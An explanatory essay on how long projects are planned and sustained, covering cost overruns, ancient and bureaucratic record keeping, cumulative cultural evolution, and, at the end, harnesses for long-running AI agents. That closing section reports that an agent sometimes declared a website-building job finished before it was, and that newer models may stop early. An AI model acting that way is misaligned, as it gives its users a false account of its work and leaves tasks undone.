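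Deliberate understatement of costs does not explain road overruns well. In Flyvbjerg's earlier data, roads on average cost 20% more and carried 9.5% more traffic than forecast. A planner who wanted to make a road look worthwhile would have exaggerated the traffic forecast. The International Transport Forum (2015), an intergovernmental body, makes this objection and proposes instead that prices and bidders' behaviour sometimes deviate from the norm in ways planners fail to predict.

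Selection can also cause overruns, even if every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose three firms bid for a job that will cost £100 million, and they estimate £90 million, £100 million and £110 million. Their average is right, but the client chooses the lowest bid and the job runs 11% over. The same happens when a government approves the projects that look cheapest. To measure this effect, researchers would also need the estimates for rejected bids and projects. Selection can't explain the late theses, since nobody picked those students for predicting early finish dates.

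In 2005, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed that people underestimate how long future tasks will take because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. The computer assignment is some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Students remembered usually finishing about a day before the deadline, but predicted that they would finish this assignment about four days before it. Predictions based on their memories would have been too pessimistic. However, the students were recalling how close to deadlines they had finished, not how long the work had taken.

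Critics such as Peter Love think researchers blame bias too readily. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that large projects are complex and uncertain, that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that some overruns come from changes to the project after work has started. A road that gains an extra lane will cost more even if the original estimate was sound. The IT data give the critics some support, because the median project did not run over budget, and it should have if most planners were too optimistic.

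### Correcting forecasts with past projects

Reference class forecasting is a systematic way to take the outside view. Flyvbjerg describes three steps: choose a group of similar past projects, find out how far each one overran, and use the spread of those overruns to adjust the new estimate.

The British government adopted the method for transport projects in the early 2000s. Its reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects, and 80% of them had overrun by 32% or less. Planners can use these figures to set a budget without guessing what might go wrong. A planner who estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million, and wants an 80% chance of staying within budget, should ask for £132 million. A planner who will accept an even chance needs to add only 15% and ask for £115 million.

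Park (2021) found in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that 39 British transport projects approved after the change overran by 5% on average. An earlier study of 50 public projects had found an average overrun of 38%. Britain had aimed for half of its projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, which didn't use the method, the target was 70%, and 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

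The before-and-after comparison exaggerates the improvement. All but four of the British projects in the later group were roads, which overrun less than most things governments buy. In Flyvbjerg's earlier data, roads cost 20% more than their unadjusted estimates. If the British roads would have done the same, adding 15% to their budgets would leave an average overrun of 1.20 / 1.15 − 1, or about 4%. Park found 4.7% for the roads. This is roughly what we would expect if estimators had kept making the same mistakes and the government had simply set aside more money.

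More realistic budgets are still useful because they help a government decide what it can afford. But the costs of individual roads in Park's sample ranged from 31% under budget to 176% over. As in the experiment with the computer assignment, the outside view seems to correct the average estimate without identifying which projects will overrun.

A larger budget can also tempt people to spend it. The method also depends on finding projects that are similar enough. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable but mixed results. In one study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

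### Whether ignorance helps

The economist Albert Hirschman saw an advantage in bad forecasts. The Cato Institute's *Megaprojects* paraphrases his argument as saying that nothing would ever get built if people knew the real costs and difficulties in advance. Hirschman thought that people underestimate their own ingenuity as well as the difficulties. In one of his examples, a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh lost its bamboo supply when the plants flowered and died. The managers found other sources and began looking for faster-growing crops. They might never have built the mill if they had foreseen the problem, because they wouldn't have foreseen the solutions.

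For this to work in general, projects that cost more than expected should also tend to deliver more than expected. Roads did carry somewhat more traffic than forecast, but rail projects on average cost 45% more and attracted 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Ignorance therefore seems a poor basis for choosing rail projects, although it has occasionally led to a good project.

### Finishing with the wrong plan

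Most of the projects in these records finished, even though their budgets or planned dates were wrong. This is partly because researchers often leave out abandoned projects. But something other than the original forecast must have kept the finished ones going.

Deadlines set by someone else had more influence on when students finished than their own predictions did. In one of Buehler and colleagues' studies, students with outside deadlines expected to finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0, and the work was due in 12.9. Only 39% met their own prediction, but 81% met the deadline. In the experiment with the one-hour assignment, the researchers set the deadline at random. Students given one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and students given two weeks finished after 9.1. By contrast, the exercise that made predictions more realistic didn't change when students finished.

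People also change what they do as they go. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that a plan is a resource people use while acting and doesn't determine each action. A canoeist above some rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut right, but will respond to the current with skills that weren't part of the plan. The plan still helps because it puts the canoeist in a good position to use those skills.

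Suchman watched people struggle with a photocopier whose help system could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button, and treated those as steps in a plan. When users misunderstood an instruction, it could keep guiding them through a task they weren't doing. In 1993, Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied that a system could handle such situations by planning if it kept taking in new information and revising the plan. Suchman's examples are good evidence against following a fixed plan, but they don't rule out frequent replanning.

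Charles Lindblom had made a similar argument about government in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). Officials can't list every possible policy and work out all the consequences, so they compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, try one, and adjust it when problems appear. A city could add buses on one route, count the passengers, and then decide about the next route, without having to predict the best network for twenty years ahead.

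Small steps work less well when a project is useful only once it is complete, like a tunnel, than when it can be used in part, like a bus network. Yehezkel Dror also objected in 1964 that small steps suit situations where the current policy is already tolerable.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner draw a nearly opposite lesson from the overruns. They argue that successful teams plan slowly and then build quickly, which leaves less time for something to go wrong. One of their examples is the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao, which Frank Gehry's team worked out in physical and computer models before construction. It opened on time and within budget. Examples like this can't show how much the planning contributed, because a team that plans carefully may also be better at building. The planning also involved a lot of trial and error, but Gehry's team did it in models, where mistakes were cheap to fix.

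Repetition may also help. Solar farms, which consist of many copies of the same panel, had the smallest average overrun in the 2026 data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to the repetition, whereas most nuclear plants are one of a kind. Builders can learn from the first hundred panels before they install the next hundred, and planners have good evidence of how long each one takes. But solar farms differ from nuclear plants in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

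A plan can also be useful when its dates are wrong. A student who hands in a thesis three weeks late may have written the planned chapters in the planned order. Builders who are behind schedule can still use the schedule to see that the electricians should come after the walls are up. Overrun records compare costs and dates, so they give little evidence of whether people chose the right steps. They also don't show how people recovered when a plan failed. A student who falls behind may just work harder as the deadline approaches, or may return to mental search and think through several ways to finish.

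## Writing and bureaucracy in history

The people who finish a very long project often didn't start it, so they can't rely on their own memories of what has been done and why. One common explanation is that projects that outlast one person's memory or life became common once societies had written records and permanent offices to keep them.

A written record has three advantages over memory. It remains after its writer forgets, leaves or dies. Someone who wasn't there can check it. A clerk can also sort and add up many records and learn something that none of their writers knew. For example, if three boat crews each write down how many stones they bring to a building site and from which quarry, a clerk can add up the notes and see that one quarry is falling behind, even if no crew visited more than one quarry. A firm's unwritten routines also preserve knowledge, but a clerk can't sort them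 or add them up in this way.

### Grain accounts in early Babylonia

Some of the oldest written records are clay tablets from Uruk, a city in what is now southern Iraq that may have had 40,000 people. Englund's *Accounting in Proto-Cuneiform* describes how officials first sealed clay counting tokens inside clay balls, then began pressing signs into tablets from about 3300 BC. About 85% of the early tablets are administrative. Small ones record single transactions, such as receipts, and larger ones combine many entries.

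A school exercise from the period shows the kind of sum involved. It lists 6,000 portions of a grain product, each needing 1/30 of a unit of grain, which makes 200 units. Englund thinks one unit was a worker's ration for a month, so each portion would feed one worker for a day. Five other dry products need 12, 12, 8, 15 and 24 units, and beer needs about 87, for a total of about 358. An administrator who could do this sum could work out how much grain to release, or notice that the bakers had used too much.

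Other tablets list labourers by sex and age, in the same format they use for livestock. They use a different number sign for young people than for adults, possibly because young people got half rations. Officials also used an artificial year of twelve 30-day months, which made long periods easy to calculate. Two accounts seem to add up a small daily allowance of grain over three years, or 1,080 days, perhaps for offerings at a temple.

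### Merer's logbook

Around 2600 BC, an Egyptian inspector called Merer led about 40 boatmen who carried limestone to the Great Pyramid. A log, which Merer probably wrote, records where the crew worked and slept each day. According to Tallet (2017), in *Les papyrus de la mer Rouge I*, the crew made two or three round trips every ten days and alternated between two quarry areas. Tallet thinks this gave the workers at one quarry time to prepare stone while the boats were at the other. If so, someone was planning at least ten days ahead, but the log doesn't record that planning.

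Merer's crew was one of four in a larger team. *An Overview*, from the second volume on the papyri, describes a separate log of the whole team by a scribe named Dedi. In what survives of one twenty-day period, Dedi wrote mostly about two other crews and mentioned Merer's only once, for the day it removed the piles of a dyke and opened the basin that let boats reach the site. So Dedi seems to have left out routine work and recorded an event that mattered to the whole project. The vizier, who directed the king's building works, was probably at the top of this chain of command.

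In Symonds's *Records of the pyramid builders*, Tallet says that the papyri were probably meant for a central archive and that many list food and tools issued to the team. Officials could have used such records to decide how much food to send and to judge whether stone was arriving fast enough, though no surviving papyrus shows them doing so.

Small, regular deliveries could have supplied the pyramid's outer casing, which needed about 67,000 blocks. Tallet estimates that one boat could carry about 30 blocks, so a crew making six or seven trips a month would deliver about 200. That makes 1,000 blocks in a five-month season and 25,000 in 25 years, so three crews could have delivered the whole casing. But Tallet guessed the load from other Nile boats. If the real load was half as large, the job would have taken six crews.

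The log is better evidence of coordination between places than of memory across generations. Work on the pyramid lasted about 25 years, so some people could have seen both its beginning and its end.

### Inca knotted cords

The Inca empire of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries kept accounts on khipus, sets of cords in which knots stood for numbers. Its subjects owed the state labour, and officials organised them in groups of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and more. Urton and Brezine (2007), in *Information Control in the Palace of Puruchuco*, suggest that orders were divided as they travelled down this hierarchy. An order for 1,000 workers would become two orders for 500, then ten orders for 100. Reports of completed work would travel back up, and officials at each level would add them together.

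Seven cords from Puruchuco, near Lima, form three levels. Numbers on one level add up to numbers on the next, and cords on the same level match or nearly match. A chronicler wrote that even the smallest community had at least four record keepers who all kept the same records, so the matching cords may have been a check against mistakes and fraud.

We can't be sure what these numbers counted. According to BioEd Online's *Scientists untangle number strings*, the textile archaeologist Bill Conklin thought they were probably animal sacrifices, and Urton accepted that this was possible.

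The purpose of cords from a storehouse at Inkawasi is easier to infer, because archaeologists found many of them under peanuts, chilli peppers and black beans. Urton and Chu describe a repeated pattern in *The Invention of Taxation in the Inka Empire*, in which a large number equals a fixed number plus one or more others. In an invented example, a cord records 500 as 20 plus 480. They think the fixed amount was a tax that supported the storehouse staff, though it could have been seed for the next planting. Either way, the cords helped officials decide how much of a delivery to set aside.

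Discover's *The Inka Empire Recorded Their World In Knotted Cords Called Khipu* describes a traditional view that anyone could read the numbers on a khipu but only its maker knew what they counted. If that is right, a successor could check the arithmetic but would need someone to explain what the numbers referred to. Urton and others think the cords carried more information than this.

### Railway reports and files

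In *Control through Communication* (1989), the historian JoAnne Yates describes how American railways came to depend on written reports. After a fatal collision in 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts set out in writing who was responsible for what and required regular reports. In the 1850s, Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie Railroad argued that a manager could supervise a 50-mile line in person but not a 500-mile one. His staff reported train positions by telegraph every hour and sent other reports daily and monthly. Managers used the hourly reports to keep trains moving safely, and the others to find the causes of delays and compare costs.

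Yates also shows that the way a firm stores its records affects what it can learn from them. For much of the nineteenth century, firms copied outgoing letters into bound books in date order and kept incoming letters elsewhere. To follow one dispute with a supplier, a clerk had to search both. Vertical files, which spread after 1893, let a firm put all the papers on a subject in one folder. A new manager could then read the history of the dispute without asking the previous manager.

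### Offices that outlast their holders

The sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known account of why organizations like this last. *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, describes a bureaucracy as a hierarchy of offices with fixed duties. Officials get their posts through training and appointment, follow general rules, work from written files, and don't own the office or its equipment. When an official leaves, the duties, rules and files stay for the next one. By contrast, a movement that depends on one leader's personal appeal faces a crisis when the leader dies.

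Weber was describing a pure type, which real offices match only in part. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1940 that officials may come to treat following the rules as the goal, even when the rules no longer serve their purpose. Files and offices can therefore keep a project going after it has stopped being useful.

In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), the anthropologist Jack Goody argued that lists and tables change how people think, because a reader can put two statements side by side, rearrange them and notice contradictions that are easy to miss in speech. He later argued that writing also changed how states ran their laws, taxes and administration.

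Critics replied that Goody credited writing with effects that come from schools and other institutions. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested this among the Vai people of Liberia, many of whom learn a local script outside school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that on most tests of general reasoning, people who knew only this script did little better than people who couldn't read. Those who knew the script did better at some tasks close to their everyday use of it, while schooling had wider effects. This is good evidence against the idea that writing by itself changes how individuals think in general, but we can learn less from it about what a society can do with several centuries of accumulated records.

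### A test on 285 societies

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for a general relationship between a society's size and its record keeping. They used Seshat, a database in which researchers code features of past societies century by century. For 285 societies in 30 regions, they combined 51 variables into nine measures: population, territory, size of the capital, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts, and money.

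They then used principal component analysis, a method that combines many related measures into a few scores. The first score rises with all nine measures and accounts for 77% of the variation between societies, so it roughly tracks overall complexity. The second accounts for 6%. It rises mainly with writing, money and texts, and falls with territory and population, so it roughly tracks how well a society handles information relative to its size.

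As the first score rose, the average second score fell until the first reached about −2.5, rose until about −0.5, and then fell again. It would have stayed level if size and information handling had grown in step. Shin and colleagues conclude that societies first grow mainly in size, then mainly in their ability to handle information, and then in size again. They call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. They interpret this to mean that a society past the Scale Threshold has trouble growing much further until it improves its records and means of exchange.

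The pattern is suggestive, but the thresholds are less firm than their names imply, partly because Shin and colleagues found them mainly by looking at graphs. The sample also leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, and many of its 414 data points come from the same regions in different centuries, so they aren't independent. By 1500 the Incas had just passed the Information Threshold on the first score, yet their second score was −2.26, far below average. Either they managed a large empire with poor information handling, or the second score, which depends heavily on writing, texts and money, undervalues their knotted cords.

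Missing data are another problem. The researchers who prepared the dataset filled gaps with several sets of plausible estimates, a method called multiple imputation. This can mislead if the gaps follow a pattern, and they probably do here, since historians know least about societies that left no writing. In another study based on Seshat, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues argued that complex societies appeared before belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They retracted the paper in 2021, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the result depended on counting missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. Shin and colleagues' dataset did not treat gaps this way, but the case shows that the handling of missing data can change a study's conclusion.

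*The two types of society* used a different statistical method to group the societies in Seshat and largely replicated earlier findings about how they cluster. Those findings are therefore less likely to depend on one method, but a new method can't correct errors in the database.

### Monuments without writing

People have also completed large works without writing. The builders of Stonehenge had no script, yet people kept adding to and rearranging the monument for more than a thousand years. At Cahokia, near modern St. Louis, people built an earthen mound about 30 metres high. We don't know whether anyone intended the final result at the start, so each site may be a series of shorter projects. They still show that a community can return to the same work for generations without written records.

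Turnbull (1993), in *The Ad Hoc Collective Work of Building Gothic Cathedrals with Templates, String, and Geometry*, argues that successive groups of masons built the Gothic cathedral at Chartres with their own local measures and techniques, without plans or a knowledge of structural mechanics. Masons who use the same template, a full-size pattern for cutting a stone, can cut matching stones years apart, even if they never meet and use different units.

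Builders can also use geometry to pass on a design without numbers. If a mason marks the middle of each side of a square and joins the marks, the new square has exactly half the area. A later team that knows this rule can use string to work out the size of an upper stage of a tower from the stage below, without a drawing of the whole tower.

Masons who built cathedrals "without plans" still made drawings. The Museum of the History of Science's *Medieval Drawing* explains that they cut full-size drawings of details such as window tracery into walls and plaster floors, and made templates from some of them. It also describes master masons as designers and project managers, so someone was planning well ahead. Columbia University's *Dynamic Geometry* points out that a Gothic building's arches and buttresses must line up, with little room for error. Masons could improvise much of a cathedral, but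 they had to plan in advance how the main parts would fit together.

Cathedrals also had financial records and permanent institutions. Clerks at Exeter kept building accounts from 1279, and some of these survive. The clergy who governed a cathedral formed a body that replaced its members as they died, much like Weber's offices. So Turnbull's argument counts against the need for a complete design, but not against the need for records or institutions.

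Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century with the west front far from complete. In the 1810s, people found two halves of a large medieval drawing of that front, and builders used it to finish the cathedral in 1880. They could have completed the building without the drawing, but it would probably have looked quite different.

Records clearly help with long projects, but some long projects don't need them. They are most likely to be necessary when a decision depends on adding up or comparing a lot of information from different places. For example, a mason can use a template to see what shape to cut, but nobody can use one to work out how much grain 160 boatmen will eat next month.

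### Which came first

Even where large projects and records appear together, historians have trouble showing that the records made the projects possible. Societies may have grown large first and then needed records. Shin and colleagues suggest that many societies in the Americas stayed small partly because they had few animals that could carry people or heavy loads, and so had less need for writing. Productive farming could also have caused both the projects and the records, by feeding builders and giving officials a surplus to count.

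Dates often can't show whether administrative advances came before or after a state's expansion. In Japan's Kansai region, the ruling clan expanded its territory during the fifth and sixth centuries, and by 600 the region had adopted Chinese-style script and fiscal policies. Shin and colleagues presume that administrative advances helped the expansion, but some of the expansion may have come first. Data at hundred-year intervals can't show which changes came first within an interval.

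Uneven survival also distorts the evidence. Clay tablets last well, while papyri from this period have not survived at Giza. Archaeologists found Merer's log only because someone left it in a dry place near the Red Sea. Spoken instructions leave even less behind, so historians may credit writing with coordination that people mostly achieved by talking. The trial in Indian textile plants avoided such problems because researchers chose at random which plants got help with records and meetings, which historians can't do with ancient states.

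## Technologies that no individual designed

The masons at Chartres inherited templates and rules of geometry from earlier teams. People inherit many techniques this way, and some are better than anyone could have worked out alone. The usual explanation is cumulative cultural evolution, the build-up of improvements over generations. It needs variation, which arises when people make things slightly differently, on purpose or by accident. It also needs selective copying, in which learners prefer the versions that work best, and retention, which means copying accurately enough to keep most of each improvement until the next.

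### Why the size of the group matters

Suppose the best bow in a group shoots an arrow 100 metres. Bows wear out, so in each generation every learner makes a new one by copying the best. Most copies are slightly faulty and shoot 3 metres less than the original, but one learner in twenty happens to make a bow that shoots 1 metre further. The next generation copies the best of the new bows.

With 10 learners, the chance that at least one improves the bow is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The best bow's range changes by an average of 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 × 3 = −1.4 metres per generation, so after 20 generations it shoots only about 72 metres. With 100 equally clever learners, the chance is 99.4%, and the best bow gains almost a metre per generation and shoots nearly 120 metres after 20. But if the 100 learners each copied a bow at random, the average range would fall by 2.8 metres per generation, so a large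 group helps only if its members copy selectively.

In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a more general model of this kind to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost useful tools after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia. Other researchers dispute his account and doubt that population size explains much of the archaeological record. The laboratory evidence is more favourable. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that improvements accumulate more readily in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly in contact.

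### Reasoning or inheritance

In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that even the simplest foraging societies depend on tools and knowledge too complex for one person to invent in a lifetime. The Inuit of the central Arctic, for example, had no long, springy wood for bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler. They gave the bows a double curve, which stores more energy, and lashed sinew to the back, where bending stretches the material. Changing one of these features affects how well the others work.

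The psychologist Steven Pinker gives more credit to individual reasoning. In his view, people build mental models of cause and effect, use them to invent tools and traps suited to where they live, and improve these inventions by trying them out. Learning from others then saves people from having to work everything out again. Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they don't think this is enough to explain how people survive in the Arctic.

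One of their arguments concerns Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island in 1846. Franklin's men starved in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six.

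An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and the survivors lost the ability to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. They remembered that these tools existed and would have benefited from them, but they could not work out how to make them. They went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

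### How to make manioc safe

Manioc, also called cassava, is the best-known example of a technique whose users can't easily see why it works. Bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide, but *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* finds that they also yield more food, which may be why the Tukanoan people of the Amazon prefer them. In a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women prepare the roots:

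1. They scrape and grate the roots.
2. They wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre.
3. They boil the liquid to make a drink.
4. They leave the starch and fibre for two more days, then bake them.

This work takes about a quarter of their day. Grating breaks the plant's cells. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* explains that an enzyme can then reach the main cyanide compound and break it down, and one of the products gives off hydrogen cyanide gas. Waiting gives this process more time. Boiling whole roots is much quicker, but the heat seems to disable the enzyme. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling them usually leaves at least half of the cyanide.

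A cook can notice bitterness, vomiting and stomach pain. Boiling reduces the bitterness and prevents the immediate illness, so it appears to work. But smaller doses over years can cause goitre or paralyse the legs, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that harmful amounts can be too small to taste. Henrich imagines a mother who drops the steps that don't affect the taste, saves hours of work, and sees her family fall ill years later. Planning further ahead wouldn't have helped her, because nothing she knew connected the cooking to the illness. But if people tend to copy healthy families, the full method can spread without anyone making that connection.

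The mother is hypothetical, and nobody recorded how the method developed. Growers also understand a good deal about the plant. The Conversation's *Cassava* describes farmers in Peru who know it is poisonous and use sophisticated breeding to manage the poison. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, question whether manioc processing is a case of blind copying. Tukanoan women choose varieties mainly for the food they want to make, so they may keep some steps because they like the bread and the drink.

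*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who have only copied a technique, without understanding the reasons for its steps, may not know how to adapt it when conditions change. For instance, a family that moves somewhere with a different variety of manioc can't tell from the old routine whether two days is still long enough.

### The wheel experiment

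In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment measuring what people understood about a technology as it improved. Students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12^4 = 20,736 possible arrangements.

Two physical principles determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make the wheel easier to spin. Moving the top or right weight outwards shifts the centre of mass and gives the wheel a better start, but also makes it harder to spin, so the best arrangement is a compromise between the two effects.

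There were 14 chains of five students, and each student had five tries. Before starting, each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's. After their tries, they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed more than 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum, although each chain had tried at most 25 of the 20,736 arrangements. Understanding did not improve. First-generation students got an average of 4.6 out of ten predictions right, and fifth-generation students got 4.5.

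In another 14 chains, students also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both principles, and 32 received one that covered just one. Those 32 understood the principle in their theory better than students without a theory did, but understood the other one worse. The theory probably led them to try a narrower range of wheels, so they saw less evidence about the principle it left out.

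### Whether the test missed what people knew

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. Students could answer "no difference" for any pair, but that answer was always wrong. A student who understood the wheel perfectly but assumed that each of the three answers was right equally often would have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time and scored only about 6.7. A student who ignored that option and guessed between the two wheels would have averaged 5, more than the students in Lille scored. The misleading option would have lowered scores in every generation, so it can't by itself explain why they failed to rise, but it could have hidden a modest increase.

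The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote two longer tests without the "no difference" option. This time, understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes a later experiment in which people received incomplete or degraded information about earlier wheels. Their wheels still improved and became more alike over generations, which suggests they were working out what was missing as well as copying.

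Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Scores on the original kind of test again had no clear relationship with wheel speed. But the theories people wrote improved over the first four generations, and people who made faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. Their own measure also has a weakness, because people read the previous person's theory before writing theirs, and some of the improvement may have come from copying good sentences.

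These results don't show whether understanding made the wheels faster. People later in a chain see better wheels and may learn from them why they are fast, even if that knowledge didn't contribute to the improvement.

### Taking the reasoning away

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, avoided this problem by varying how useful reasoning could be. In two experiments with 900 people in total, they compared three versions of the task. Some people adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that followed the same rules, without knowing that they represented a wheel. For a third group, the computer had assigned each arrangement a random payoff, so a good result gave no clue about where to find a better one.

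Payoffs rose over the generations in all three groups, even the one with random payoffs. People in that group could improve only by trying something, noticing that it paid more, and passing it on. In the first experiment, their average payoff rose by 1.3 pence per generation, compared with 1.6 pence for people using sliders that followed the wheel's rules.

People who could reason about causes still earned more, by about 11 pence per try in the first experiment. Part of this advantage was luck, because people like symmetrical arrangements and these happened to make good wheels. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues made one weight heavier and rewarded slow wheels, so the preference for symmetry no longer helped. The advantage fell to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. After that, better wheels were harder to find without trying arrangements that didn't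 roll at all, and a rough idea of the causes was less useful. Knowing that the task involved a wheel made no detectable difference to payoffs, which counts against Osiurak's emphasis on a special ability to reason about physical objects.

This is the best evidence on the dispute so far, and it supports parts of both positions. Copying and selection can improve a design without anyone understanding why it works, but reasoning speeds up early progress. Olivier Morin had made a similar point about the original experiment in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noting that the students avoided arrangements that were bad for both acceleration and speed. But adjusting four sliders is very different from inventing the wheel, and Saral and colleagues acknowledge that creating something new may take more reasoning than improving something that exists.

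### What Hadza bow makers know

Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed skilled bow makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who depend on their bows, and compared their beliefs about the trade-offs in bow design with engineering research. According to Space War's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, boys start imitating bow making as young as three and are very good at it by early adulthood. Yet older hunters had no more causal knowledge than younger ones, and the researchers found no evidence that people with more causal knowledge made better bows. Boyd concluded that complex technologies can evolve with "only partial causal understanding".

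Pinker could accept much of this, since partial understanding is still some understanding. The interviews may also have missed knowledge that makers use while shaving down wood but can't put into words, just as the wheel test may have missed what builders knew. And today's makers are reproducing a design that already works, whereas the people who first improved it could have understood more or been lucky more often.

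### Passing on a method

Populations can also accumulate procedures that people carry out in their heads. In 2022, Bill Thompson and colleagues published an experiment in which 3,450 people had to put a hidden sequence of numbers in order. A fixed procedure, or algorithm, makes this much easier. For example, a person can compare two neighbouring items. If they are in the wrong order, the person swaps them and steps back one place, and otherwise steps forward. Repeating this always sorts the whole row, without the person ever having to look more than one step ahead.

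In one experiment, researchers arranged participants in 20 populations and passed their solutions down through 12 generations. Few people discovered the best algorithms. Complex and effective algorithms tended to survive when learners could choose whom to learn from. Otherwise, they often died out, and populations settled on worse ones that were easier to pass on. One person's discovery could therefore benefit many people who would not have made it, as long as they could tell whose method was worth learning.

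Copying can also make up for a weakness in people's planning. In the box task from Huys and colleagues' experiments, people tend to stop considering a route once it reaches a large loss. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* studied this task with chains of people, and performance improved over the generations as people copied earlier solutions. Someone who would never have looked beyond the loss could still follow a predecessor's route through it. Adding an algorithm without this bias to some chains helped for a while, but people copied its solutions less often than equally good human ones, and the benefit faded.

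### What is special about human culture

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing examples of animals building up complex, useful behaviour that individuals couldn't learn alone. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to people. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex. But a song doesn't solve a practical problem as a kayak does, so this example doesn't fully answer the 2011 claim.

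Morgan and Feldman think human culture is distinctive in that it can keep developing without limit, whereas animal traditions eventually stop. Morgan hypothesizes that this may be because people can keep longer sequences of goals and subgoals in mind. If so, individual planning matters to cultural evolution even when nobody plans the final technique, because people must be able to learn and carry out processes as long as the one for manioc. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, use computer models to study how a culture could become open-ended.

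### A search spread over many people

Cumulative cultural evolution is a real search, since people produce different designs, compare them and keep the better ones. But the search spans a population and many generations, and each person may make only a few of the comparisons. Someone who saw only the finished manioc process could easily conclude that a chemist had planned it. People who use the process can benefit from the search without repeating it, just as people inherit a firm's routines without knowing the reasons for them.

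This kind of search can also handle consequences that arrive too late for anyone to plan around, as long as people eventually copy those who did well. But it is slow, requires many failed attempts, and works best when each small change is useful by itself. A student writing a thesis gets only one or two attempts, so a population can supply the statistical methods through this kind of search but can't try thousands of versions of that thesis. The student still has to choose a question, decide which inherited methods suit it, and notice when they don't.

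## AI agents that work with notes, files and teams

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a project that runs for days produces far more. Developers therefore divide long work into sessions. Each session starts with no memory of the last, so the agent harness has to supply whatever the agent needs to know.

### Inside a harness

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a simple harness in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). Its engineers had Claude build a copy of the company's own chat website, roughly as follows:

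1. The first session turns the request into a list of more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply, and marks them all as failing. It also creates a progress file.
2. Every later session begins by reading the progress file, the feature list and the log of saved changes to the code.
3. The agent starts the website and checks that the basic functions still work, in case the last session broke something.
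4. It picks one failing feature, writes the code and tries it out in a browser as a user would.
5. If the feature works, the agent marks it as passing, saves the code and adds a note to the progress file.

The engineers added these parts because, without them, the agent tended to attempt the whole website at once, run out of room in its context window halfway through a feature and leave the next session to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a session would also sometimes see that much of the website worked and declare the job finished. The feature list gives the agent a next step and a definition of "finished". Newer models may still stop early, since Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a November 2026 guide for developers, has a section on what to do when a model ends its turn before the work is done.

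In the first session, the agent plans the whole project by deciding what the 200 features are. But the harness doesn't prompt it to write several plans and compare them, and in later sessions the agent mostly works through the feature list.

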